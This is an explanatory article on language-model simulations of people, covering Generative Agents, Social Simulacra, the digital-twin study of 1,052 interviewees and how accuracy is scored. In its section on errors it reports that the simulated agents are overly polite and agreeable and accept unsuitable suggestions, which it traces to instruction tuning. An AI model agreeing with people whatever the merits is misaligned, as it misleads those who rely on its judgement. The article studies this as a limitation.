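# Simulated populations built from language models: what they have been used for and how they fail

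## What is a simulated population, and where did the idea come from?

A simulated population is a set of software agents, each representing a real or invented person. A language model writes the agents' answers and actions. Researchers, companies and public bodies build these populations to learn, for example, how groups of real people would vote or what they would do under a new rule. The practice took its present form around 2022, once language models could answer a questionnaire in character. The goal is much older, and in 1960 an American company offered a presidential campaign something similar using punch cards.

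### How a language model plays a person

A language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. It draws one of these, adds it to the text and repeats until it reaches a stopping point. Developers first train the model on a vast body of text, much of it from public websites, and commonly train it further for particular uses, such as following instructions (Simmons and Hare, 2023, *Large Language Models as Subpopulation Representative Models*). A user can then steer the model just by changing the text it starts from.

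To simulate a person, the user starts the model from a description of one. This text is the persona prompt. Here is an invented example, with a survey question attached:

> You are a 61-year-old woman living in rural Ohio. You finished high school, work part-time in a pharmacy, go to church most Sundays and think of yourself as a political independent. Should your state raise its minimum wage? Reply with one letter: A for yes, B for no, C for not sure.

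The model returns "A". The program drew that letter from a set of probabilities, perhaps 70% for A, 25% for B and 5% for C, without looking up what any such woman thinks. A second run might return B. If the user sets the program to take the most likely letter every time, a thousand copies of the woman would all answer A, even though the probability of A was only 70%.

Running the model a few hundred times, with a new description for each respondent, produces a survey. Agents that only answer questions are called simulated respondents, or silicon samples. A digital twin is an agent built from data about one real person, and its prompt can be very long. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) gave the model transcripts of interviews that lasted about two hours and averaged 6,491 words. Generative agents also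 keep a record of past events and interact with other agents, like the 25 inhabitants of a small virtual town in *Generative Agents* (2023).

Describing a person to a model does not guarantee that its answers will vary believably, as those of different people would. One prompt in *LLM Generated Distribution-Based Prediction of US Electoral Results, Part I* (2024) told the model that it was "literally a random" American from a given group, not the group's average, and asked it to pick a presidential candidate. For a rural Christian in Pennsylvania, the model still chose the majority's candidate almost every time.

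### Three different claims

People who report that a simulation "works" may mean that an agent matches one person, that a set of agents matches a population's answers, or that agents who interact reproduce how a society behaves. Each of these claims needs separate evidence.

Suppose 60 of 100 voters favour a proposal and 40 oppose it. A simulation with 60 in favour and 40 against matches the totals exactly, but it could still be wrong about many individuals. If it assigned the answers at random, it would be right about only 52 or so of the 100 voters. This hardly matters for estimating overall support, but it matters a great deal for deciding which voters to visit.

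A simulation can also be right about most individuals and still get the total wrong. If 52 of 100 people are in favour and 48 are against, a simulation that gets 90 people right but turns ten supporters into opponents will produce a count of 42 to 58, and the wrong side wins. In a more extreme case, Park and colleagues found that giving everyone the sample's most common answer to each question in the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, was correct 59.3% of the time. A population built that way would contain no disagreement. Park and colleagues therefore score individual accuracy separately from distortions of the whole sample, such as answers that vary too little.

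A simulation can also fall in between, getting the averages of many groups right but filling each group with identical people. In *Frontiers in Making up People* (2026), the computer scientist Ben Recht complains that language models answer for all computer science professors in their forties who blog as if they were one person.

Social dynamics add a further difficulty because people in a society respond to what others do, while a survey records what each person answers alone. The sociologist Mark Granovetter illustrated this in 1978 with an imaginary crowd of 100. One person will riot unprompted, another will join once one person is rioting, another once two are, and so on up to 99, so everyone riots. If someone who needs two rioters replaces the person who needs one, only the first person riots. A simulation could therefore describe 99 of the 100 people exactly and still predict that everyone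 will riot when only one person does.

*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) points to social patterns, such as segregation, that appear even when the simulated individuals are crude and rather alike. This makes those patterns easier to simulate, but it also means that reproducing one is weak evidence that the agents resemble people.

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, June 2026) shows the gap in real data. Language models replayed a large experiment in which people on a network repeatedly chose to cooperate with their neighbours or to defect. If two neighbours both cooperated, each earned 7 units. If only one defected, the defector earned 10 and the cooperator earned nothing. If both defected, neither earned anything. Among people, cooperation fell early and then levelled off. The best of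 nine models, a version of Meta's Llama 4, produced the same curve.

Individually, the agents behaved differently from people. With 625 players on a regular grid, cooperation rates varied more among people (standard deviation 0.170) than among agents (0.069). The agents also responded differently to their neighbours' latest moves. Even the agreement on the curve deserves some caution, because Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues chose this model from the nine for coming closest to the human results.

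### Voters on punch cards

The Simulmatics Corporation, which an advertising man founded in New York in 1959, made claims only about populations. For John F. Kennedy's presidential campaign, its social scientists used surveys of more than 100,000 voters to sort the electorate into 480 types. According to Digital Trends, one type was "Midwestern, rural, Protestant, lower income, female". For each type, the company recorded views on matters such as McCarthyism and the hydrogen bomb. Punching the cards took a long time, but a query then took about 40 minutes.

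The campaign could use the simulation to ask what would happen if Kennedy took a firmer line on civil rights, or talked more about his Catholicism and about prejudice against religious minorities. The Saturday Evening Post's *The People Machine* (2018) gives the answer on Catholicism as "the net worst has been done", meaning that Kennedy had already lost most of the votes he would lose over his religion. Newspapers later called the simulation a secret weapon, but the Computer History Museum's *IF/THEN* judges that they overstated its effect on the election. The company closed in 1970.

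Simulmatics still depended on people's answers to pollsters. In 1962 Orrin Clotworthy, who was a CIA officer at the time by the agency's account, proposed in its journal predicting elections without polls. The essay, *Some Far-Out Thoughts on Computers*, opens by asking what the coffee crop, bullfight attendance and refrigerator sales have to do with who will be the next president of Guatemala. Clotworthy concedes that the answer is perhaps nothing, but argues that every vote has a cause and that a computer that tracked the causes could "bypass the voter himself". This would obviously appeal to an intelligence service, since interviewers can hardly collect an honest sample of opinion in a police state.

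Clotworthy wanted to begin with elections because an analyst can count the ballots and compare them with the forecast. In 2026, Recht made a similar distinction between forecasts of a vote, which analysts can eventually check against the result, and simulated measurements of "public opinion", which they can only compare with other surveys.

The essay also argues that a single person, like a single gas molecule, follows an erratic course, but that in a large group the erratic movements cancel out and leave a pattern a formula can describe. Simulating one individual, such as Mao, would take a "stand-in brain" loaded with his experiences and reactions, which Clotworthy thought would be possible by about 2000. The gas analogy is weaker for present-day systems, because errors cancel only when they are independent, and a thousand agents running on one language model are likely to share its mistakes.

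### From rules to descriptions

Other researchers of the period did let simulated people affect each other. In 1963, Robert Abelson, who also worked on the Simulmatics voter model, and Alex Bernstein published a simulation of local referendum controversies. Modellers still rebuild it, as in *An extended replication of Abelson's and Bernstein's community referendum simulation*. Such programs came to be called agent-based models. In them, many individuals follow written rules and interact, and the researcher watches what pattern emerges.

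The best-known example is the economist Thomas Schelling's 1969 model of segregation. *Mechanistic Models in Computational Social Science* (Holme and Liljeros, 2015) describes how it works. The model scatters individuals from two groups over a square grid, leaving some squares empty. It then repeatedly picks an individual at random and moves them to an empty square if the share of their neighbours from their own group is below a threshold. With a threshold of one third, someone with eight neighbours stays put if at least three are from their own group. Yet the grid ends up divided into districts far more uniform than the threshold requires. Schelling concluded that strong segregation can arise even among people who do not actively avoid the other group.

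People can learn from the model without believing that families choose homes this way. Its assumptions fit in a paragraph, and a critic can change the threshold and run it again. Holme and Liljeros quote an old argument for such programs, that writing one "forces one to be specific about the variables in interpersonal behavior". They add that researchers have used these models mostly to test whether an explanation is consistent or to explore possible outcomes, and less often to forecast.

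Agents that follow explicit rules can do only what the programmer foresaw. Schelling's agents, for example, cannot worry about rents or read a leaflet about a new school. With a language model, a researcher can describe a tenant and a leaflet in ordinary English, and the model will write what the tenant does next, even though no one has coded a rule for leaflets.

A rule still determines how the agents behave, but it now lies somewhere in billions of numerical settings, where nobody can read it. In Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues' experiment, the nine models received identical incentives on an identical network and settled at markedly different levels of cooperation. When Schelling's model gives a new result, the researcher can point to the threshold that changed, but here the researcher can only say which language model was used. An agent can give a reason for its choice when asked, but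 that reason is also generated text and need not describe what produced the choice.

*SocioVerse2* (2026) reran ten classic rule-based tasks, including Schelling's, with language models making the decisions. On a scale where 1 means full agreement with the rule-based results, the three language models averaged between 0.885 and 0.900. The best score was within about 0.01 of the agreement between the rule-based model's own runs. In the Schelling test, agents given the same numerical information as the rule followed the same course as the rule-based agents, and all were satisfied by step 12. This is good evidence that language models can carry out a known rule, but the comparison doesn't test whether people follow that rule.

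### Measures of success

Researchers have scored simulated populations since the voter simulations. *Election Simulation* (1965) discussed the Simulmatics results in terms of correlations and root-mean-square error across American states. Tests of language-model agents often use these two measures and three others. The examples below are invented.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
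| Mean absolute error | The average size of the misses, ignoring their direction | Misses of 1, 1 and 10 points give (1 + 1 + 10) / 3 = 4 points |
| Root-mean-square error | Square the misses, average them, take the square root; large misses count for more | The same misses give √((1 + 1 + 100) / 3) = 5.8 points |
| Correlation (*r*) | How closely two sets of figures rise and fall together, from −1 to 1 | Real support of 40, 50 and 60% in three regions, simulated support of 60, 70 and 80%: *r* = 1 |
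| Test-retest agreement | How often people give the same answer when asked again later | The same answer to 8 of 10 questions two weeks later: 80% |
| Normalised accuracy | The agent's accuracy divided by the person's own test-retest agreement | An agent matches 68% of answers, the person 80%: 68 / 80 = 0.85 |

The correlation in the table is perfect even though every simulated figure is 20 points too high, because correlation measures whether the simulated figures rise and fall with the real ones, not whether they are at the right level. It also depends on which quantities are compared. On the grid, Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues' simulated cooperation rates correlated with the human ones at 0.61, but the changes from one round to the next correlated at only 0.28. The mean absolute error was about 8 percentage points.

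Normalised accuracy divides an agent's accuracy by the rate at which people repeat their own answers, because people are inconsistent and an agent shouldn't be expected to predict them better than their own earlier answers do. In Park and colleagues' study, participants repeated 79.5% of their survey answers after two weeks. The best agents that worked from self-reports alone, without training on other participants' answers, matched 72.8% of participants' answers, a normalised accuracy of 0.92.

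*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) cites interview-based agents that reached 85% of participants' own consistency, which does not mean that they got 85% of the answers right. On the same scale, giving everyone the most common answer to Park and colleagues' questions scores 59.3 / 79.5, or 0.75, without using any information about the individual, so the useful part of the scale lies above 0.75.

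A high score on one set of questions may not carry over to another. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) reports that the Twin-2K-500 digital twins reached 87.7% of the human ceiling for individual accuracy. But on new material, digital twins' responses correlated with those of their human counterparts at only about 0.20.

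## How did Park's first simulated communities work?

Joon Sung Park, a computer scientist at Stanford University, populated his first two simulated communities with fictional characters. The first, in 2022, simulated the users of online forums that did not exist yet. The second, in 2023, was a game town whose 25 inhabitants had invented names, jobs and families. Because the characters had no real counterparts to survey, Park's team asked human judges whether the results were believable.

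### A forum before it has members

Many problems with an online forum appear only once it has a large membership, so a test with a few people won't reveal them. *Social Simulacra* (2022), by Park, Lindsay Popowski and colleagues, presents a tool that fills a new forum with generated members so that its designer can look for such problems before opening it.

Suppose a designer wants to start a forum where people in one city swap garden plants. She writes down its goal, its rules (no selling, for instance) and ten short descriptions of members she expects, such as a retired teacher with a greenhouse. A language model adds more descriptions until there are 1,000. The program then gives the model the goal, the rules and one of the personas, and the model writes a post for that member. Another prompt adds the post and a second persona, and the model writes the second member's reply. Programmers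 call a sequence where the output of one prompt goes into the next a prompt chain.

Some of the generated members break the rules, which is useful to the designer. The model can write spam and insults as readily as advice about tomatoes because its training text contains many examples of all three.

The tool has three functions. Generate fills the forum with simulated posts. WhatIf lets the designer add a comment to a thread, such as a moderator's warning, and see how members might respond. Multiverse produces other versions of the same thread.

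To test the tool, the team generated threads for 50 communities on the discussion site Reddit and asked people to tell them from real ones. Guessing would make the judges wrong half the time. They were wrong 41% of the time, so they could see some difference, but not much. When the threads were written by crowdworkers, people paid for small online tasks, the judges were wrong 32% of the time. The personas made the generated threads more convincing, since the judges were wrong only about a third of the time when the team left them out.

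A simulated forum can misrepresent a real one even if each of its threads looks real. Suppose one in thirty real threads turns into a quarrel, but one in three generated threads does. A judge might find every generated quarrel convincing, but the designer would still badly overestimate how many moderators to recruit.

Sixteen designers also tried the tool and refined their designs after reading what it generated. A thread is useful for this if it reveals something the designer overlooked. If simulated nurseries fill the plant forum with advertisements, she can write a clearer rule about advertising, even if no real nursery would have joined.

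*Social Simulacra* states that the tool "will not predict the future". It also warns about bias in the language model and about false negatives, which are problems that real members would cause but the generated ones did not. False negatives are especially hard to deal with because a designer gets no hint of a problem the tool never generated, whereas she can dismiss a far-fetched one when she reads about it.

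The program used a persona to write each post or reply, but the generated members had no memory, so nothing carried over to the next thread. This is good enough for a forum of strangers, but a believable neighbour has to remember what happened the day before.

### A town of 25 characters

*Generative Agents* describes Smallville, a town in the style of the computer game The Sims, with a cafe, a bar, a park, a college dormitory and shops. Each inhabitant starts as one paragraph of text. John Lin's paragraph makes him a pharmacy shopkeeper who loves to help people, lives with his wife Mei and their son Eddy, and has known the couple next door for a few years. The program splits the paragraph into statements and stores them as John's first memories.

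At each step of the game, a version of ChatGPT writes a sentence about what each agent is doing, such as "Isabella Rodriguez is writing in her journal". The game turns the sentence into movement on a map. If Isabella makes an espresso, the game prompts the model to describe what happens to the coffee machine, and the machine's status changes from "off" to "brewing coffee". The game updates agents only on what is within sight, so their knowledge of the town can go out of date.

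Users can also change the state of objects or speak to an agent as its "inner voice". If a user sets Isabella's stove to "burning", she will turn it off and remake her breakfast. When a user, as John's inner voice, told him to run for election, he decided to run and told his wife and son. The paper describes agents as doing things only as shorthand, and compares them to animated Disney characters, which seem to act for themselves but don't.

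### Choosing what to remember

Everything an agent observes goes into its memory stream, a list in ordinary English. Each entry describes what happened and records when the program created and last retrieved it. The list soon grows too long to fit into a prompt. When the team summarised all of Isabella's experiences and asked what she was passionate about, she gave a vague answer about collaborations and cleanliness. She talked instead about making people feel welcome and planning events, such as a Valentine's Day party, when the program picked out relevant memories.

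The program picks memories by giving each one a score:

score = α₁ × recency + α₂ × importance + α₃ × relevance

Recency falls by half a percent for every hour of game time since the program last retrieved the memory, so after *h* hours it is 0.995 to the power *h*. The language model rates the importance of each new memory from 1 (mundane, such as brushing teeth) to 10 (such as a break-up). It gave 2 to cleaning up a room and 8 to asking out a crush.

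Relevance is how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation. A language model converts the text describing each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which can be pictured as an arrow. The program then takes the cosine of the angle between the two arrows, which gets closer to 1 as their directions get closer.

The three measures have different scales, so the program rescales each to run from 0, for the lowest value among the memories, to 1, for the highest. It then adds them with equal weights (each α is 1) and puts as many of the top-scoring memories into the prompt as will fit.

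In *Architecting Generative Agents*, a Stanford lecture, Park (2024) introduces retrieval by asking students how they would answer a friend who asked what they were most looking forward to. Suppose someone asks Isabella this, and she has only three memories. The numbers are invented, and the arrows show the rescaling.

| Memory | Hours since last retrieved | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
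|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isabella and Maria planned a Valentine's Day party | 10 | 0.951 → 0.75 | 7 → 0.83 | 0.85 → 1 | 2.58 |
| Isabella's oldest friend is moving away | 40 | 0.818 → 0 | 8 → 1 | 0.40 → 0.31 | 1.31 |
| The refrigerator is empty | 1 | 0.995 → 1 | 2 → 0 | 0.20 → 0 | 1.00 |

If the prompt has room for only two memories, it leaves out the refrigerator. If someone asks Isabella what she needs from the shop, the relevance figures become 0.30, 0.15 and 0.80. The refrigerator then comes first with 2.00, followed by the party with 1.82 and the friend with 1.00.

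Retrieving a memory also makes it count as recent again, so an agent is more likely to retrieve it next time. The agent can therefore keep returning to a subject simply because it came up before.

The scheme has been reused in Mesa-LLM, a library for agent-based modelling. Its *Source code for mesa_llm.memory.episodic_memory* cites the paper for the method of rescaling the measures and adding them with weights.

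### Reflection and planning

Agents were poor at drawing conclusions from observations alone. The team asked Klaus Mueller, an agent playing a student, which of his acquaintances he would choose to spend an hour with. The model chose Wolfgang, his dormitory neighbour, because Klaus met him most often, though only in passing.

The team therefore added a step called reflection. It starts when the importance ratings of an agent's latest experiences add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day. The model reads the agent's 100 most recent memories and proposes three questions that it could answer from them, such as what Klaus is passionate about. The program retrieves memories for each question, and the model draws conclusions from them and cites the ones it used. One conclusion was that Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification.

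These conclusions go into the memory stream, where later reflections can build on them. With reflection switched on, Klaus chose Maria, who shares his interest in research. Reflection can also preserve mistakes, because wrong conclusions are stored in the memory stream too.

Agents also need plans. When the team gave the model only Klaus's background and the time, and asked what he should do next, he had lunch at 12, again at 12:30 and again at 1, though each lunch was believable by itself. To prevent this, the program has the model sketch the whole day in five to eight parts, then divide these into hours, and the hours into pieces of 5 to 15 minutes.

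Agents can depart from their plans. At each step, the model determines from the agent's latest observations whether the agent should react. In one example, John sees Eddy taking a walk, and the program retrieves John's memories that Eddy is composing music for a class and likes to walk in the garden while thinking about it. The model suggests that John ask about the composition. The program then rewrites John's plan from that moment on and generates the conversation line by line, using each agent's memories of the other.

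### The believability study

The team tested the agents by interviewing them after two days of game time. The interview had 25 questions, five each on self-knowledge, memory, plans, reactions and reflections. For example, the team asked who was running for mayor, and "Your breakfast is burning! What would you do?"

A hundred evaluators, recruited online, each watched a replay of one agent's life and could read its entire memory stream. For one question of each kind, they ranked five answers from most to least believable. The complete system produced one answer, and three ablations (versions with some parts switched off) produced one each. A crowdworker who had watched the same replay wrote the fifth in the character's voice.

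The team converted the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a system that Xbox Live has used to rank players. Two versions with equal ratings should each win about half of the comparisons between them.

| Who or what wrote the answers | TrueSkill rating |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 29.89 |
| System without reflection | 26.88 |
| System without reflection or planning | 25.64 |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 |
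| System without observations, reflection or planning | 21.21 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the system with none of the three kinds of memory. The real gaps between versions of the system may be larger than the measured ones, because every version answered from memories that the complete system had accumulated. A weaker version left to run for two days would have accumulated different and probably less coherent memories.

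The paper also reports a gap of about eight standard deviations between the top and bottom versions of the system. These standard deviations, of about 0.7, express TrueSkill's uncertainty about each rating, and they shrink as more rankings come in. The size of the gap is therefore good evidence that the order is right, but it does not measure how much more believable the best answers were.

Beating the crowdworkers is also a modest achievement. The team included them to check for basic competence and did not regard them as the best that people could do. A professional actor or novelist might well have done better. Park checked the quality of the crowdworkers' answers to one question, and other workers redid four of the 25 sets.

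More importantly, there was no real John Lin whose answers the evaluators could use for comparison, so they could judge only whether an answer suited the character and the life they had watched.

### A party and an election

The team also studied the town as a whole. At the start, only Isabella knew she wanted to hold a Valentine's Day party at the cafe, and only Sam Moore knew he was running for mayor. After two game days, the team asked all 25 agents about both.

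Thirteen agents, including Isabella, knew about the party, and eight, including Sam, knew about the candidacy. The team checked the agents' memory streams for the conversations in which they had heard the news and found that none of them had made it up.

The agents also got to know each other. The share of pairs who knew of each other rose from 16.7% to 74%, or from roughly 50 to 222 of the 300 possible pairs. Of 453 answers about whether an agent knew another, six were made up.

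Isabella spent the day before the party inviting guests, gathering materials and decorating the cafe. Five of the twelve agents she had reached, directly or through others, turned up. The team interviewed the other seven. Three had conflicting commitments, including the painter Rajiv, who was busy with an upcoming show, and four said they were interested but had not planned to go.

"We didn't design anything at a societal level," Park says in Stanford HAI's *Computational agents exhibit believable humanlike behavior*. This is fair in that no rule required agents to pass on invitations, but the team did give Isabella the idea for the party and Maria a crush on Klaus, whom she invited.

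The figures come from one run of two game days, which took several days and cost thousands of dollars. In another run, Isabella might have met fewer people on the first morning, and the news might have stalled. The team also didn't compare the spread with how news travels in a real town. The result shows that agents can pass on an invitation and act on it, but not that 13 out of 25 is a realistic number.

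### What went wrong

*Generative Agents* describes its agents' errors in detail. Some occurred because the program failed to retrieve relevant memories. Rajiv said he hadn't been following the election closely, even though he had heard about Sam's candidacy. Tom was unsure whether there would be a Valentine's Day party but knew he had to discuss the election with Isabella there. The program had retrieved his memory of that arrangement but not of hearing about the party.

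Agents rarely invented whole events, but they did add details. Isabella knew that Sam was running for office and added that he would make an announcement the next day, which the two had never discussed. Yuriko said that her neighbour, Adam Smith, had written *Wealth of Nations*, because the language model had confused him with the eighteenth-century economist. Similar errors could occur in any simulation of people with familiar names or well-known jobs.

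Other errors concerned social norms. The dormitory bathroom held only one person, but some agents walked in while it was occupied because dormitory bathrooms usually hold several. A few agents went into shops after closing time. As agents learned about more places, they also made odder choices, and some began going to the bar for lunch. The team thought that better descriptions, such as "one-person bathroom", could solve some of these problems.

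The agents were also too polite and agreeable, which would be harder to fix. Mei often greeted her husband formally, asked politely about his day and ended by telling him it had been good to talk. When other agents suggested a Shakespeare reading or a professional networking event for the party, Isabella rarely said no, even though the ideas did not suit her character. Over time her own interests changed too, and she told an interviewer that she was very interested in literature.

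The paper suggests that this comes from instruction tuning, the further training that makes a language model follow users' requests. If so, the problem lies in the model itself, and giving the agents a better memory will not fix it. In a game, this only makes the town rather dull. But if a council used such agents to rehearse a dispute over a new road, the agents might agree because the model is agreeable, whatever the merits of the road.

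The team also expected agents to inherit stereotypes from the language model and to be less believable as members of marginalised groups, on whom there is less data. The test lasted only two days, so it did not show how well the characters would hold up over longer periods.

### Believable or accurate

Believability was an old goal in computer animation and games, and a character can be believable without imitating a real person. Park (2024), in *Believability vs. Accuracy*, another of the Stanford lectures, traces the goal to Disney's animators and to the computer scientist Joseph Bates, who in 1994 wanted interactive characters to create the same illusion of life. Park describes the evaluation of *Generative Agents* as essentially "a behavioral Turing test", after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether people can tell its conversation from a human's. Park calls the result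 "still only a plausible simulacra".

To measure accuracy, researchers have to collect data on what people did and check whether the simulation reproduces it. As of autumn 2024, Park thought that simulations had passed such tests for whole populations. It was still unclear whether they could do so for individuals, and Park was "not sure" about interacting groups. The later study of 1,052 people tested individual agents against the people they represented.

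Making a simulation more accurate can make it less believable. Real people give flat answers, contradict themselves and forget what they said last week. A judge who sees only the transcript might mistake these habits in a simulated person for bad writing.

The error can also run the other way. According to *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025), a review of social simulation with language models, fluent and assertive language can lead evaluators to overrate the quality of what they read. Language models are good at producing fluent text, so human judges may be especially likely to overrate their output.

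*Generative Agents* advises that simulated people should never replace real ones in studies or design. It recommends using simulated people for early prototypes, when participants are hard to find, and for testing theories that would be risky to test on real people.

Many researchers nevertheless kept using believability as their main test, even when they wanted to learn about society. Larooij and Törnberg, in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), reviewed 35 papers on simulations with generative agents. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective judgements of whether the simulation looked right, and 22 used such judgements as their only primary method. At best, researchers argued that their simulation resembled human behaviour in some respects, and at worst they asked a language model to rate its own believability.

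Other researchers have used human judges much as Park's team did, but drawn stronger conclusions. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) describe researchers who present judges' failure to tell human from generated text as evidence that a simulation is valid. They argue that such tests may be useful for exploring ideas but cannot rule out systematic bias in the model's answers. For example, a model could write a convincing explanation of why a retired miner supports a carbon tax, and judges could accept it, even if hardly any retired miners support one.

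The problem persists in later work. *Calibrating the Instrument* (2026) cites work that describes the gap between believable agents and realistic collective behaviour as the central unresolved tension. *"Hot-Blooded" vs "Cold-Blooded"* (October 2026), which simulates childhood aggression, found that many researchers still relied on surface-level or subjective assessments.

Some newer work is more careful in its claims. *SocioVerse2*, which has run simulations with 19,235 agents, can compare a simulated society with and without a policy. It treats the difference as a result within the simulation and says that claims about real-world effects need outside evidence.

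## How closely does an agent match the person it is modelled on?

In the summer of 2024, Park's team turned from invented characters to real people. They interviewed 1,052 Americans, built an agent to model each one, and asked both the same questions so that they could compare individual answers. The study has since gone through four versions, and its best-known figure, 85%, is often misquoted. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked digital twins of other Americans new questions and found a much weaker match.

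### Two hours with an AI interviewer

A survey firm recruited the participants from an online panel, with quotas for age, gender, race, region, education and party. The sample was somewhat more educated than intended, with only 2.3% not having finished high school, against a target of 10.6%. About 1,500 people completed the first session, and the study includes the 1,052 who also completed a second one.

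The first session began with a spoken interview of about two hours. The interviewer was an AI, and participants knew this. It asked 99 questions from the American Voices Project, an existing interview study of life in the United States, starting with a request for the person's life story. Because other researchers had written the script, Park's team could not slant it towards the tests that followed. After each answer, a language model decided whether to ask a follow-up question, and it asked about 82 per interview. Someone who mentioned enjoying nature as a child in New Hampshire might be asked about favourite trails.

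Participants then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey and a 44-item test of the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They also played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

The main agents needed no training. In the latest version, each is a prompt to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 containing material about one person and up to four questions. The team compared agents given five demographic facts, a short self-description, the interview transcript, the person's survey answers, or both the transcript and the survey answers. The survey material left out the answers the agent had to predict and, for the personality test, every question about the same trait.

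### Accuracy on the General Social Survey

Park and colleagues scored the agents on 150 of the survey's questions and counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the person's. In the last column of the table, 0% is the score from giving everyone the most common answer and 100% is the score from the person's own retest.

| Source of the prediction | Correct answers | Share of the way to the retest |
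|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 0% |
| Agent with demographic facts | 60.4% | 5% |
| Agent with survey answers | 69.3% | 50% |
| Agent with interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Agent with both | 72.8% | 67% |
| Fine-tuned open model with both | 75.2% | 79% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Many simulations give the model only a few demographic facts about each person. Here, agents built that way scored barely higher than always guessing the most common answer. With GPT-4o, the OpenAI model used in the earlier versions, they scored 56.2%, which was lower than guessing the most common answer would have scored.

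Agents built from interviews and agents built from surveys did about equally well, although the survey agents had often been given the person's answer to a closely related question. An agent predicting a person's view of sex before marriage, for instance, had that person's view of sex between teenagers of 14 to 16. The interview agents had only what came up in conversation. A language model that read 200 of the transcripts judged that they stated the answer to 10.5% of a person's survey questions, and stated or implied it for 41.4%. For example, one participant's remark "I've been on disability for about 17 years" implies that the participant has no supervisor at work.

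The transcripts contained a stated or implied answer to 26% of the questions on political attitudes and voting, compared with 70% of those on facts and behaviour. Where a transcript contained no clear hint, the interview agents were still about 5 points more accurate than the demographic agents. In Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*, Park compares this to how a good friend, or perhaps a therapist, could predict someone's answers.

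The team reached 75.2% with a different method, by taking Qwen3.5-27B, a model anyone can download, and training it further on other participants' answers to the same questions. The model's accuracy was 69.0% before this training. When the team trained it with only demographic facts about each person, it reached 62.2%, so training could not replace the interviews and surveys.

Training also removes the agents' main attraction, their ability to answer questions nobody has asked yet. A conventional prediction program without a language model reached 72.6%, about the same as the best untrained agents, but it had to learn from about 840 other people's answers to each question. With 200 people's answers, it reached 69.8%, about the same as the interview agents.

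### What the 85% means

The 2024 preprint, then titled *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, reported that interview agents reached a normalised accuracy of 85% on the General Social Survey. This means the agents replicated people's answers 85% as accurately as the people replicated their own, as Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* correctly states. If people repeat about 80% of their answers, the agents match about 68% of people's answers. The Decoder wrongly reported that the agents predicted responses "with 85% accuracy", and a summary page for the preprint makes the same mistake.

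Peng and colleagues objected that the result was hard to judge without knowing how far the interview questions overlapped with the survey questions. For a later version of the study, *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*, the team screened all 54,694 pairs of survey and interview questions, first with a language model and then by hand. They dropped 27 survey questions that the interview had more or less asked already, such as whether the person was married. On the remaining 150 questions, the interview agents got 65.7% right and people repeated 79.5% of their own answers, which gives a normalised accuracy of 65.7 / 79.5, or 0.83. Normalised accuracy was 0.82 for survey agents and 0.86 for agents given both sources.

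The fourth version, of 18 November 2026, has another new title, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. It replaces GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5, which raised the accuracy of both the interview agents and the demographic agents by about 4 points, so the benefit of the interview stayed at about 9 points. The main text now gives raw accuracy next to the retest figure, and normalised accuracy has moved to the supplement. The new raw accuracy of 72.8% corresponds to a normalised accuracy of 92%, up from the old 85%.

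Normalised accuracy can exceed 100%. Suppose a woman has a 90% chance of saying yes each time she is asked a question. She will give the same answer twice 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). An agent that always says yes will match her 90% of the time, so its normalised accuracy will be 0.90/0.82, or 110%. Real agents behave somewhat like this. When the team ran the agents with both sources a second time for 200 participants, the agents repeated 95% of their survey answers, while the people themselves repeated 80%.

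Three members of the team, including Park, have since co-founded Simile, which develops simulations of human behaviour. The team collected the data and ran the first analyses before the company was founded, but made the revisions afterwards.

### Personality and money

The agents also matched people well on personality. For each person, the team correlated the agent's five trait scores with the person's own. The average correlation was 0.73 for demographic agents, 0.83 for interview agents and 0.86 for agents with both sources, compared with 0.95 between people's original scores and their retest scores.

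The agents failed to match their human counterparts in the economic games. In the trust game, which was played from both sides, one player has $3 and can send any part of it to a stranger. The amount sent triples, and the stranger decides how much to return. In the public goods game, each of four players has $4 and can put some into a common pot, which doubles and is then split equally. The others were the dictator game, in which one player divides $5 between two people, and a prisoner's dilemma.

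The demographic agents' choices differed from people's by an average of 0.274 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the interview agents' by 0.285, so the two-hour interviews did not improve accuracy. People sent 68% of their money in the trust game and put 74% into the common pot in the other game. Agents given both demographics and interviews sent 52% and put in 56%, close to the 50% that the model chose in both games when it had no description of anyone.

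This may be partly because people rarely say anything in a life-story interview that would reveal how they play such games. The language model that searched the transcripts found grounds to infer a choice in only 5.5% of cases.

### Eight distortions of the whole sample

The fourth version also measures eight distortions of the agents as a group. The first six concern survey answers, and the last two the experiments and games.

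| Distortion | What the figure measures | Demographic agents | Agents with both sources | Fine-tuned model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean bias | Error in a question's average answer, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Variance compression | Spread of answers relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Distributional distance | How far answers would have to move along the scale to match people's distribution, in answer steps | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0 |
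| Over-constraint | How strongly answers to different questions go together | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Dimensionality collapse | Share of all variation that lies along a single dimension | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
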